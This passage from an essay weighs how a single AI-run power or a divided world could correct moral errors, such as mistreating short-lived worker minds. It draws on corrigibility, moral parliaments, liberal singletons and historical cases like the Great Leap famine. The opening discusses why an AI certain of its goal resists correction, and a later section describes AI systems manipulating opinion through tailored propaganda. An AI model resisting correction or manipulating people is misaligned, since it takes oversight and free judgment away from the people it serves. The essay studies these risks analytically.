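The main exception is a mind that is unsure what is valuable. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), drawing on Russell, observes that a system certain of its goal has no interest in correction, while an uncertain one has much less reason to resist it. Suppose Builder wants to do whatever is really valuable and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that distress matters. A critic who makes a good case for the workers would then help Builder do what it already wants to do.

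Designers might also build goals that accept updates from outside. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a version that also covers any new agents the goal gives a mind a reason to create, so a mind that accepts updates has no incentive to build a successor that resists them. But someone has to send the updates, and a mind with nobody above it needs its own way of weighing the possibilities.

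Bostrom (2009) proposed handling moral uncertainty through a parliament of moral theories, although he called it only a kind of metaphor. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the decision-maker thinks it is, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Newberry and Ord favour a rule under which an option with 10 percent of the votes has a 10 percent chance of winning, so that even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority.

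Say that Builder gives 90 delegates to achievement and 10 to welfare, and the parliament considers three policies.

| Policy | Worth to achievement delegates | Worth to welfare delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present practice | 100 | 0 |
| Give the workers short shifts and pain relief | 95 | 60 |
| Stop using workers | 0 | 100 |

If each side votes for its favourite, the lottery is worth 90 to the achievement delegates and 10 to the welfare delegates. Both sides do better under the middle policy, so all the delegates vote for it. Under ordinary majority rule, the achievement majority could have ignored the welfare minority.

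A lottery would sometimes choose a policy that almost everyone rejects, so Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if there will be a lottery, even though the option with the most votes will win. This works only if the delegates don't know the real rule, which is easy to stipulate for an imaginary parliament. If Builder ran real copies as delegates, they would probably work out the rule, and the majority would stop making concessions.

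These delegates have a motive to object and some power to make their objections count. Their independence depends on Builder, which decides how probable each theory is. A theory that Builder considers impossible or has never thought of gets no delegates.

### When the mistake is in the weighing

Newberry and Ord illustrate the effect of procedure with the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40 percent probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 percent to the view that pigs matter too but clams don't, 10 percent to the view that all animals matter, and 20 percent to a strict ban on pork. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the lentil curry least.

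| How Kira decides | Why this dinner wins | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most probable theory | The human-welfare view has 40 percent | Pork pie |
| Pick the meal most likely to be permissible | It has 50 percent, against 40 for the pie and 30 for the curry | Linguine with clams |
| Let delegates bargain | No delegates strongly object to it | Probably lentil curry |

Kira's opinion of each theory is the same in every row, so what she eats can change without any change in those opinions. If she uses the wrong procedure, she may choose the wrong dinner even if she gives every view its proper weight.

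The order of votes can matter as much. Suppose the delegates split into three equal groups. The first prefers policy A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. If the parliament votes on two policies first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore pick the result without silencing anyone. Newberry and Ord note that the parliament could avoid inconsistent sequences of choices by settling everything in one enormous decision, but that this would be too complex to be of much practical use.

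Builder can't easily ask the parliament to fix its own procedure, because the parliament would have to use that procedure to decide. If the rules give welfare too few seats, the delegates who benefit can vote to keep those rules. Builder could run several parliaments under different rules and investigate whenever they disagreed. This would reveal a problem like Kira's, but not a fault that all the parliaments shared. For example, if Builder's way of updating probabilities wrongly removed a tenth of the remaining welfare seats at each review, 10 seats in every parliament would shrink to about one after 20 reviews.

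Newberry and Ord admit that fully specifying the parliament may be roughly as hard as working out the ideal form of government. A single mind that took its doubts seriously would thus have to work out how to share decisions among parties that disagree, much as a group of separate powers would. It would also have no neighbours whose different answers might show that its own was bad.

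## A single power that protects dissent

A single mind has no neighbours that might show it a better answer, but a single power could deliberately maintain some. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain varied societies in different regions, so that one that stagnated or turned cruel could copy better ones nearby. The discreet machine he imagines could do this by preventing the societies from conquering one another and leaving nearly everything else to them. Such a liberal singleton would enforce a few rules, chiefly against conquest and coercion, and otherwise protect disagreement and experiment. If it worked, critics with very different values could live in it safely, and one authority could still carry out a reform everywhere.

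### Three designs and four questions

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known description of such an order in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thinks people differ too much for any one society to be best for everyone. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people form communities, live by their own ideals and leave when they like, but may not force their ideals on anyone else. A central authority keeps communities from invading one another, settles their disputes and protects the right to leave. Nozick trusts filtering more than design: people try many ways of living, and the ones nobody wants disappear.

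The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wants a weaker centre. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) compares a free society to a group of islands whose peoples tolerate one another. The communities in such a society needn't be liberal themselves, as long as their members are free to leave. Kukathas accepts that some will treat their members badly, but thinks it more dangerous to let one authority decide what justice requires and impose it on everyone.

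The blogger Scott Alexander gives the central power more duties in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and offers a ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. A government called UniGov then stops wars and cross-border pollution, and prevents communities from broadcasting to others that don't want to listen. It gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave, enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and makes every child take a class about the other communities.

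Anyone building a liberal singleton would have to decide what is fixed, who may amend it, what dissenters may do, and who restrains the enforcer.

| | Nozick | Kukathas | Scott Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | Individual rights, including the right to leave | Freedom to associate and to leave | Bans on war, pollution and unwanted broadcasts; free exit; a class for every child |
| Who may amend it | Room for improvement, but no set procedure | No single body | The wizard, then UniGov, by no stated procedure |
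| What dissenters may do | Leave or found a community | Leave | Leave at public expense or found a community |
| Who restrains the enforcer | Left to existing work on checks and balances | Many separate authorities | Nobody in particular |

Dissenters might speak against a practice, leave the community, start another with a different practice, or refuse to take part. Speaking mainly helps to propose corrections, and a rival community helps people detect errors by showing that the alternative works. Leaving and refusing help to get corrections accepted, because the community loses the labour of anyone who does either. In Scott Alexander's example, factory owners might finally let people unionize after all their workers had gone to a communally owned factory down the road.

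He doubts, though, that many people would go. Canada borders the United States, has a similar economy and language, and has policies that many Americans prefer, yet hardly any of them move there for that reason, because they have homes, jobs and friends where they are. Kevin Carson criticizes a plan for thousands of corporate mini-states whose residents could leave but would have no say, arguing that freedom takes more than a choice of landlords. Dissenters therefore need protection where they already live, and some way to influence what happens there.

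### When the fixed rules contain the mistake

Suppose the founders forbid anyone to coerce a person, and define a person as a mind that can plan a life. The enforcer will then protect the ruling minds but not the short-lived workers, who don't meet the definition. A community may free its own workers, but if it smuggles a neighbour's workers to safety, the enforcer must treat this as theft and return them. If there were instead twelve independent states, one that sheltered the workers could at least refuse to return them, though it might have to fight a war over it.

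The variety that Bostrom recommends doesn't help much here. Societies can learn from one another only about things they are free to vary, so if the same rules apply everywhere, no society can show what life would be like without them. The enforcer could exempt one region from one rule at a time and compare the results. This would be safe where the exemption protects more minds, but exempting a region from the ban on coercion would produce victims.

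The founders could also make the rules easier to amend. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* draws an analogy with the US Constitutional Convention, in which the aim is to lock in a deliberative process that allows experiment, rather than lock in a particular outcome. But a process can contain the same mistake. If only minds that can plan a life may vote on amendments, the workers' defenders have to win over an electorate that excludes everyone they are defending.

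Making protection easier to extend than to withdraw might help. Suppose twelve communities vote on which minds to protect. Each independently has a 40 percent chance of supporting an extension that is warranted, and a 10 percent chance of supporting one that isn't. If an extension needs seven votes, about 16 percent of warranted extensions will pass and almost no unwarranted ones. If it needs only four, 77 percent of warranted extensions will pass, along with 2.6 percent of unwarranted ones. Withdrawing protection could still require nine votes.

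Under such a rule, the civilization would sometimes protect things that can't be harmed and then find it hard to stop. For example, switching off a calculator might become a crime. The rule also depends on the communities judging independently. If copies of one mind ran all twelve, every vote would be unanimous and the threshold would make no difference.

### Minds that can't leave

Scott Alexander thinks UniGov's most important task is to protect children. In his example, conservative Christians start a community, and one member's daughter turns out to be a lesbian atheist. She can go to the nearest UniGov embassy and fly to another island the next day. If anyone tries to stop her, UniGov destroys their city. The compulsory class is for children who don't know they can leave, or who believe leaving would be wicked.

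None of this would work for the workers, who exist for a few hours, barely enough time for the class. Their makers could also design them not to want to leave. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, warns that states might manufacture members whose values already match their own, and so never need to lock anyone in. A visitor would learn very little by asking such members whether they were happy there.

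The enforcer would therefore have to limit what kinds of minds a community may create and how it may treat them. Scott Alexander distinguishes a strict principle of harm, under which a government stops only violence and theft, from a loose one that also covers indirect harms, such as the effect of tobacco advertisements. He worries that the loose principle would revive all the old fights over how other people should live. But even the strict principle doesn't settle the workers' case, because causing a mind distress is a direct harm only if that mind matters. If the enforcer takes no position on which minds matter, it is in effect siding with the makers.

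If the enforcer does take a position, it needs the power to enforce that position inside every community. It would have to inspect the computers that minds run on, and the same access would let it watch dissidents. Kukathas would probably see this as a reason to tolerate the abuse. That seems a bad tradeoff when a community can create billions of victims in an afternoon.

The enforcer might be able to use rules that don't require a final answer. It could let inspectors from other communities question any created mind, forbid makers from designing minds that hide distress, and limit the number of created minds while the question remains open. These rules would leave much of the workers' distress in place, but they would keep the evidence available.

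Outside intervention can end a local wrong that might otherwise have lasted. Ramsahoye mentions that the British East India Company banned sati, the burning of Hindu widows. He adds that the global connections that broke up such local lock-ins could also produce a worldwide one. An enforcer with the power to end a wrong in every community can also use that power to impose one on all of them.

### One community outgrows the rest

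A ban on conquest doesn't stop a community from growing. Suppose twelve communities start with equal resources, and one grows by 3 percent a year while the others grow by 2 percent. After about 246 years, the faster one will own as much as the other eleven combined (ln 11 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 246). If it grows faster because it uses workers, the enforcer will then collect half its taxes from the community with the most to lose from reform.

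Goldstein and Salib doubt that early advantages last. Rockefeller and Carnegie began with enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor US Steel dominates world markets today. They argue that markets move resources to whoever can use them best, and that an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. But as they note, the US government also broke up Standard Oil. It could do so only because it was stronger than the company, so the example supports having an enforcer, provided it acts before the largest community becomes too strong to break up.

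A community may also reduce experimentation as it grows, even if it breaks no rules. *Exit Voice and Empire* (2014) observes that when one group is very dominant and successful, people do better to nudge it towards their own views than to build an alternative. Critics may then gather in the largest community, where they would have more influence, while the small communities that might have tested their ideas lose members. Criticism could continue, but critics would have fewer examples to support it.

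The enforcer could give each community one vote regardless of size, which would limit a large community's political weight without limiting its growth. A rich community might respond by splitting into fifty nominally separate ones. The enforcer would then have to judge which communities are really independent, much as an election officer would have to judge which copies of a mind count as separate voters.

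### When persuasion ends disagreement

A community might also win over all the others without breaking any rule against force. Ramsahoye describes AI systems that tailor propaganda to each person's weaknesses, or steer opinions so gradually that the change feels voluntary. If everyone came to agree that the workers don't matter, no dissent would be left to protect. If they all agreed instead that the workers do matter, the enforcer might not be able to tell whether good arguments or manipulation had convinced them.

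Scott Alexander's solution is to let each community decide how much outside information it receives. That would stop a takeover by propaganda, but it would also let the owners of workers block every argument for freeing those workers. Ramsahoye calls the extreme case "meta-dystopian enclosure", in which every society is a closed system that neither people nor ideas can leave. He hopes for borders open enough to allow moral progress and closed enough to prevent a hostile takeover, though nobody knows what level of openness would do both, or whether any would.

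The compulsory class is an exception to the right to keep information out. UniGov's representatives teach it in every community, so any mistake in the lesson reaches every child in the archipelago. Teachers from several rival communities would be safer than teachers from UniGov.

Rules about how people persuade may be more practical than rules about what they may say. The enforcer could require persuaders to publish every message they send, so that critics could answer even those meant for one listener. It could also limit how fast a doctrine spreads. If a new doctrine reached one more community every ten years, the last of twelve would have 110 years to see what it did to the first. But the delay does more harm when the doctrine is true. If the doctrine were the case for the workers, those in the last community would suffer for another 110 years before it reached them.

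### Who restrains the enforcer

*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star* makes the fair objection that the magician introduces a government that solves every problem that arises. Scott Alexander imagines that people will be fiercely patriotic about UniGov because it lets them stay different from one another, but patriotic citizens may be slow to notice when their government oversteps.

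In 1995, the political scientist Barry Weingast stated the general dilemma that a government strong enough to protect property rights is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), he answers that rulers respect limits when their subjects can coordinate against a violation. A ruler may survive resistance from one group but not from all of them, and so tries to wrong one group while the others stand aside.

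Suppose the enforcer can take 3 units a year from one of two communities. Each community loses 1 unit if it resists, and resistance works only if both resist. When the enforcer targets the first, the second saves 1 unit by doing nothing. But if this ends their cooperation for good, the enforcer can take 3 units from either of them every year. If it chooses at random, the second community will lose an average of 1.5 units a year. The second community does better to lose 1 unit now by resisting, if that deters further attempts.

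The enforcer can break up this alliance by giving the second community some of what it takes from the first and promising never to target it. The communities must also agree on what counts as a violation, or one will resist while the other sees nothing wrong. Weingast thinks a constitution helps by giving everyone the same list of limits. In his main example, English kings could abuse the Whig party while the Tories stood aside, until James II threatened the Tories too. The parties united to remove him in 1688 and then agreed on things no king was allowed to do.

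This answer favours short, clear rules. Everyone can see whether the enforcer has blocked someone from leaving, but communities could argue for years over whether it has inspected a workshop too thoroughly. This creates a conflict within the design, because protecting created minds requires detailed judgement that is hard to police.

Weingast's mechanism also does not protect the workers. Communities defend one another because any of them could be the next victim, but no ruling mind will ever become a worker, so the communities lack that reason to protect workers. If the enforcer and all twelve communities profit from the workers, they can coordinate perfectly and still leave the workers no better off.

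Subjects also need a way to resist the enforcer, even if it is a machine with no human supporters to desert it. The communities could keep control of something it needs, such as its electricity or the keys to its weapons. If the keys expired every month and eight of the twelve communities had to renew them, any five could disarm the enforcer by refusing, including five that wanted to conquer the other seven.

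### Whether a restrained power is still a singleton

Bostrom says a singleton must be able to stop internal threats to its supremacy, so an enforcer that five communities can disarm is not one. But he also counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, even though its voters can remove its government. In that case the singleton is the whole republic, and the enforcer is one of its offices.

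Whether this order is a singleton therefore depends on what happens after the communities disarm the enforcer. If they must choose another under the same constitution, and no group can break away or overturn it, the order remains a singleton with a replaceable government. If each community can instead leave with its own army, they are separate powers that have agreed to share a police force. It may be unclear which of these a constitution has created until someone tests it.

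If the enforcer can act without the communities' consent, it can free all the workers at once, but only if it wants to. If it needs eight of the twelve communities to agree, five that profit from the workers can block it. A liberal singleton therefore gives up some of a single power's advantage in correcting mistakes in exchange for protection against a bad enforcer.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that liberal societies would create such an authority. They are responding to a paper on lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a dominant institution has uncontested military and economic power. They say that no institution in history has had such power, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights all help to prevent it. They see no reason why groups with different values would give up these protections when they could make agreements through contracts and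 legislation. A serious enough danger of war might be a reason, though frightened people may also accept an enforcer without asking who will restrain it.

A singleton might be impossible to remove once established. Bostrom thinks one could become permanently stable if surveillance and mind control let it stop every internal challenge. A liberal singleton would have to forgo these tools or let someone else control them.

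### The long reflection

A civilization that doesn't yet know which values are right might use a protected peace to find out before it does anything permanent. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have called this the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and could debate what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that it would be worth spending many centuries on this before locking in values or spreading across the stars.

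Goldstein and Salib object that liberal societies grow, and growth changes them. An economy that grows 3 percent a year is more than 360 times as large after 200 years. A society can't spend two centuries preparing for that change while it is happening, so the reflection might have to hold growth back. They ask whether it would require bans on space settlement and AI development. If it wouldn't, they suspect the reflection is what liberal societies have been doing for centuries.

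MacAskill says in a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (January 2026) that superintelligence could make so much thinking possible that the reflection might not need to last long. A shorter reflection helps only if thinking speeds up more than everything else does. If the reflection took one year and the economy doubled every month, the economy would end the year 4,096 times as large, a far greater change than 200 years of 3 percent growth would produce.

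A better reply is that the proposal concerns permanent decisions, and many kinds of growth don't require any. A civilization could build factories and cure diseases while leaving other galaxies alone. It would still need an enforced ban on claiming them, because a power that waited alone could lose everything to one that didn't. A long reflection among rivals therefore needs either a liberal singleton or a treaty that works almost as well as one.

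Goldstein and Salib also consider handing the task to a superintelligent AI that could do millions of years of thinking in an hour. Requiring society to obey its verdict would be illiberal. If the AI had to win people over like anyone else, it might persuade almost nobody. Any moral reformer faces this difficulty, but the AI could at least publish its reasons and answer objections one by one.

A long debate is also hard on anyone whose treatment is under discussion. If each worker lives six hours, a 200-year reflection would span about 292,000 generations. The civilization would need temporary rules for treating workers from the start, and those rules would depend on values it hadn't finished examining.

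### Viatopia

In the same essay, MacAskill introduces the broader idea of viatopia, a condition in which a society may not know what the best future looks like but is well placed to reach something close to it. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia, and he says Nozick's framework and Scott Alexander's archipelago could be read as others. He uses the analogy of travellers lost in the wilderness, who should climb to higher ground even if they don't know where they are going.

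He contrasts viatopia with designing a perfect society, which has a bad record, and with Popper's approach of fixing problems one at a time. He doubts that piecemeal reform is enough because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to decide which come first. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe, open options, and debate in which better arguments win. A civilization could have most of these and still mistreat the workers who might even produce its wealth, and the quality of its debate matters most for those workers.

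Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, also sees the greatest trouble there. People disagree about which arguments are better, so they can't easily agree on a process that favours the better ones. Another commenter, David Mathers, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's example of the travellers is a partial answer, since people can often agree on useful next steps without agreeing on a destination. But he also wants these structures to be too stable for anyone to overturn easily. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* lists a world government among the things that could lock values in, and a stable viatopia could also do so if its founding rules contained a mistake.

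Goldstein and Salib's objection concerns MacAskill's formal definition of a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50 percent of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a few well-meaning people could seize power and end democracy, with a 20 percent chance of creating a society worth 50 percent of the maximum. A liberal society would be certain to achieve 45 percent. The coup is worth 10 percent on average (0.2 × 50), but it offers the only chance of reaching the threshold. Goldstein and Salib say they are unsure which choice viatopian thinking recommends.

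MacAskill's essay came out seven months before the objection, but it can be used to answer it. The definition describes a kind of society without requiring anyone to maximize the chance of reaching it. Someone who cares about expected value should choose the liberal society, even though it falls short of the threshold. MacAskill also counts a society's whole history as part of an outcome, so people who think a dictator's seizure of power spoils what follows can say that such a seizure could never lead to a near-best future.

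Goldstein and Salib count a failed coup as worth nothing, and the comparison depends on that assumption. If a failed coup left the liberal society intact, the gamble would be worth 46 percent (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 45), slightly more than the certain 45. But the gamble becomes the worse choice if a failed coup destroys more than about 3 percent of the liberal society's value, which it easily could.

It also depends on the plotters having good values, and nearly everyone who plans a coup believes their own values are good. If only one such group in four were right, and the others achieved nothing of value, the 20 percent chance of success would shrink to a 5 percent chance of success with good values.

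## How unified and divided states have corrected large policy errors

Nobody has ever governed the whole world, so history can't show how a singleton would correct its mistakes. It does show how separate states have corrected theirs, and whether having neighbours helped. When one state goes wrong, competition from rivals, outside intervention, emigration and the example of better societies can all limit the damage. Bostrom adds the gradual arrival of technology and science from elsewhere, and says that none of these five mechanisms would work in a bad singleton.

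Cases where these mechanisms worked are easy to find. In January 1979, Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge, who had ruled Cambodia for less than four years while well over a million people died. In 1989, so many East Germans left through neighbouring countries that their government soon lost control, but the same government had built a wall in 1961 that closed off their exit for 28 years. The more useful questions are how reliably and how quickly the mechanisms work, and what disadvantages come with the divided world they require.

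### One emperor and several patrons

Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming emperors sent seven large fleets under Admiral Zheng He across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. Then the court stopped the voyages, and China had no other ruler who could continue them. Christopher Columbus could seek support from several rulers. The king of Portugal turned him down, his brother looked for support in England and France, and the king and queen of Spain also refused before agreeing in 1492. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) quotes Jared Diamond's view that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation".

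Suppose each of five rulers independently has a 20 percent chance of backing an unusual proposal. The chance that at least one backs it is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20 percent with only one ruler.

Columbus is a strange example of error correction, though, because the experts who advised against him were right. He badly underestimated the distance to Asia, and his crew would probably have starved if an unknown continent hadn't been in the way. Having several possible patrons gave a bad argument and a harmful project more chances to succeed, and the voyages led to disaster for the people who already lived in the Americas. Similarly, if each of twelve powers independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing to create a new kind of suffering worker, the chance that at least one is willing is 72 percent.

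It is also not obvious that the Ming court made a mistake, since the fleets were expensive and the empire's most dangerous enemies lived on its northern border. Columbus is famous because he found land, and few people remember the captains who persuaded a ruler to pay for a hopeless voyage and drowned. Starting the comparison from a famous success therefore makes it look as if rulers usually benefit from backing unusual proposals.

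### Exiles and competing courts

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues more broadly that European thinkers who angered one ruler could often move to another's territory, and that rulers competed for the prestige of employing famous scholars. Thomas Hobbes fled from England to Paris in 1640, wrote *Leviathan* there, and fled back to England after it offended the French clergy and his fellow exiles. John Locke wrote his defence of religious toleration while hiding in the Dutch Republic.

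Many of Europe's rulers would have liked to silence such critics, but a ban worked only if every state enforced it, and the rulers couldn't coordinate. This protected the critics, though the same weakness can stop ten powers from ending a practice they all regret.

Mokyr doesn't think political division was enough by itself. Scholars also needed a shared audience, which they had because they wrote to one another across borders, read Latin and bought printed books. An exile whose ideas reached only one small state would have had little influence. The dates support Mokyr, because Europe was divided for about a thousand years before the scientific advances he wants to explain. According to Ko and colleagues, it had 37 states in the year 600 and 114 by 1300. Twelve artificial powers that blocked one another's messages would also lack a shared audience, even though they were divided.

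### What division costs

Ko and colleagues built a formal model to compare a unified continent with a divided one. In the model, people live along a line, and each state taxes its people to pay for an army whose strength fades with distance from the capital. Without an outside threat, a single empire needs no army, but two states must each keep one in case the other attacks, so their people pay higher taxes for no benefit.

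When invaders arrive, the empire defends only as many people as it must to prevent a revolt. The two states have already built larger armies against each other, and these protect at least as much of the continent. The model therefore predicts that division is wasteful in peacetime but limits the damage from invasions.

Historical data fit this fairly well. In 1750, the Chinese government collected the equivalent of 11.8 grams of silver per person, about 6 percent of the cost of bare subsistence. European states collected an average of 58 grams, or 27 percent. Wars between settled states were more common in Europe, but they rarely caused a whole society to collapse. Before 1750, only two European wars killed more than five million people, compared with five in China. China lost about a third of its population during the Mongol conquest, between 1223 and 1292, and perhaps another quarter when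 the Mongols' dynasty fell. Ko and colleagues warn that all such death tolls are highly speculative.

A divided continent could also have terrible wars. The Thirty Years War, fought mostly in Germany, killed about as many people as the worst conflicts in Chinese history.

The comparison has a more basic problem, because the threat that made China vulnerable may also have unified it. Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with an increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the long-run probability that China was united. In their model, an empire withstands a severe threat from one direction better than separate states do. A divided China might therefore have suffered even more from the Mongols. Europe's more than one hundred states also fought, traded with and copied one another, so they were not independent, and the comparison has closer to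 two cases than a hundred.

The model is also about surviving invasions rather than noticing mistakes, but the two are connected because a society that collapses loses much of what it has learned. Ko and colleagues suggest that China's population crises repeatedly interrupted its technological progress because knowledge at the time existed mostly in people's heads. Artificial minds could store their knowledge in many places, so they might recover much faster.

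### The Great Leap famine

In 1958, Mao Zedong's government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China quickly and organize its farmers into huge communes. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed more people than any other in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates from 16.5 to 45 million deaths.

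At a party meeting in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and dismissed him, then purged officials who seemed to share Peng's doubts. That autumn, the government took too much grain from the countryside, and famine deaths peaked the following spring. Peng had detected the error in time, but Mao refused to accept it. Mao's response also made later errors harder to detect, because it gave officials good reason to hide bad news.

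The economist Amartya Sen argues that a free press and elections would have prevented this. He observes that no functioning democracy with a reasonably free press has had a major famine. The government learns of a shortage from newspapers, and opposition parties hold it accountable if it does nothing. India, for example, had a major famine under British rule in 1943 but none on that scale after independence.

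Sen doesn't claim that this works for every kind of suffering. He and Jean Drèze estimated that India's higher death rate in ordinary years led to more deaths every eight years than China's famine did. The press reports famines but rarely covers malnutrition that kills a steady number of people every year. The short-lived workers' distress would also be part of ordinary life, so even a free press might give it little attention.

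Sen's comparison supports protecting critics within a state rather than dividing power among several states, because India was also one large country and its newspapers didn't need a foreign government to protect them.

Suppressed criticism was only part of the problem. Meng and colleagues calculated that after the government took its share, the countryside still had almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass starvation, but the food was in the wrong places. They also found that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect.

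They argue that this happened because the government used past harvests to decide in advance how much grain to take from each region, and couldn't adjust when a harvest failed. It also took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose the government plans to leave each of two regions 100 units of grain. It expects one to harvest 200 and the other 120, so it orders 100 from the first and 20 from the second. If both harvests fall 15 percent short, the first region keeps 70 units (170 − 100) and the second keeps 82 (102 − 20), so the more productive region has less to eat. If the government had known the real harvests and adjusted its orders, it could have taken 72 units instead of 120 and left each region the 100 it needed.

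Meng and colleagues estimate that this inflexibility explains between 32 and 43 percent of the deaths. Officials had exaggerated harvests, so the researchers reconstructed them from information such as weather and soil. They also checked the pattern of deaths against the number of people from each birth year who were still alive in 1990. Another study they cite attributes about 16 percent of the deaths to local political radicalism. Even a government that welcomed criticism would have struggled if reports arrived too late for it to change its orders. A machine that received honest reports from every village each hour could avoid that delay, but it could still punish the people who sent them, as Mao did.

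China had neighbours throughout, so the famine also tests the five mechanisms. The mechanisms didn't prevent it, and some began to help only about twenty years later.

| Mechanism | During the famine | Around 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals overtake the state | Far too slow to save anyone | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had grown much richer |
| Outsiders intervene | Nobody did | Nobody did |
| People leave | The government stopped peasants from migrating | Many had fled to Hong Kong |
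| Ideas filter in | Peng's fate discouraged anyone from using them | The government invited foreign firms and advisers |
| Better neighbours serve as models | Little sign of it | China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, had visited Japan and Singapore to see what worked |

### How the same state changed course

Once China's leaders accepted that they had a crisis, they could act quickly. In 1961, they closed the communal kitchens and began importing large amounts of grain. But they kept collective farming until after Mao died in 1976.

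In late 1978, eighteen households in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly agreed to divide their collective's land and farm it separately, which national rules still forbade. Anhui had suffered some of the worst losses in the famine, and its provincial leaders let such arrangements continue. Harvests improved, Deng's government gradually came to approve, and by the end of 1983 nearly all of China's farming households worked under similar contracts. A country with about 800 million rural people had abandoned collective farming in five years. If each province had been a sovereign state, the reformers would have had to persuade every government separately.

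The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann uses the term "experimentation under hierarchy" for the way China turned such local trials into national policy. A local government tries something new with the centre's permission, or at least its tolerance. If the results look good, the centre promotes the experiment as a model, has other places copy it and only later writes a national law. China handled foreign investment this way, starting with a few special economic zones on the coast. This is evidence that a single power can learn from variety within its territory, as Bostrom hoped a good singleton would.

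However, the same state had used local models to spread the Great Leap. One of the first communes appeared in Henan province in April 1958. False reports of record harvests encouraged others to copy it, and by the end of the year almost the whole countryside had done so. A trial helps the centre only if the people running it can safely report that it failed. It also has to measure the right thing. Counting grain, like Builder's counting of proofs, would not reveal harm to a group whose welfare the centre ignored.

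The reform's success is also weak evidence for the method Heilmann describes. Farmers returned to household farming fairly easily because they had practised it until the 1950s, and nobody knows what would have happened if the central government had allowed it everywhere at once.

### Democracy and economic growth

Because there are so few famous cases, economists have looked for patterns across many countries. Most of this research compares democracies with autocracies, so it shows the effects of dividing power within a state, not of having several states. It also measures growth, which doesn't reliably show whether a state has corrected a moral error. Economies that relied on slavery could grow, and abolition was a correction whether or not it raised incomes.

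Simple comparisons of income in democracies and other states are misleading. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) uses data in which average income per person was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 elsewhere, but many of the democracies may have been richer for other reasons. Dictatorships also tend to collapse during recessions, as Daron Acemoglu explained to MIT News, so a new democracy often starts with a slump it didn't cause and looks unsuccessful for several years.

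Acemoglu and colleagues followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes away from it. Their main method compares countries that changed with countries that had similar recent incomes but didn't change:

y₍c,t₎ = βD₍c,t₎ + γ₁y₍c,t−1₎ + … + γ₄y₍c,t−4₎ + α₍c₎ + δ₍t₎ + ε₍c,t₎

Here *y* is the logarithm of income per person in country *c* and year *t*, and *D* is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. The four earlier incomes account for the recession, α for lasting differences between countries, δ for worldwide changes in each year, and ε for everything else. The estimate of β is about 0.79 percent. The four γ terms add up to about 0.963, which means incomes are very persistent, so the effect accumulates to about 17 percent after 25 years and roughly 21 percent in the long run (0.787 / (1 − 0.963)). The 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run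 effect is wide, at about 7 to 35 percent.

Two other methods gave similar results. One uses the fact that countries often move towards or away from democracy in regional waves, which makes it easier to separate the effect of democracy from that of a country's own economic troubles. It suggests a gain of about 25 percent over 25 years. The waves also show that neighbours influence one another's institutions, both towards democracy and away from it.

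*Is Democracy Doomed?* (Marginal Revolution, 2019) points out that even if the estimate is right, democracy explains hardly any of the income gap. A 20 percent gain would raise $2,074 by about $415, or 7 percent of the gap.

Later studies found smaller or less certain effects. Eberhardt's *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (2022) allowed the effect to differ by country and found an average long-run gain of about 10 percent. He also removed data to test how much the results depended on particular observations. The estimate based on regional waves lost statistical significance after he removed 3 to 7 percent, while his own remained significant until he had removed at least a third.

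*The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) questions the assumption that countries would otherwise follow parallel growth paths, since some may be better placed to benefit from new technology whatever their form of government. Using data on 148 of the original countries, Pesaran and Smith got nearly the same result as Acemoglu's team when they kept that assumption. When they dropped it, the estimated effect of democracy shrank and was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't show that democracy has no effect on growth, but it makes the 20 percent gain a weak basis for any larger argument.

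### Autocracies as a gamble

Researchers agree more that results vary more among autocracies than among democracies. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates differ more between centralized societies and change more within them over time. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. According to *The autocratic gamble*, long-term growth still varies more across autocracies when richer countries are left out.

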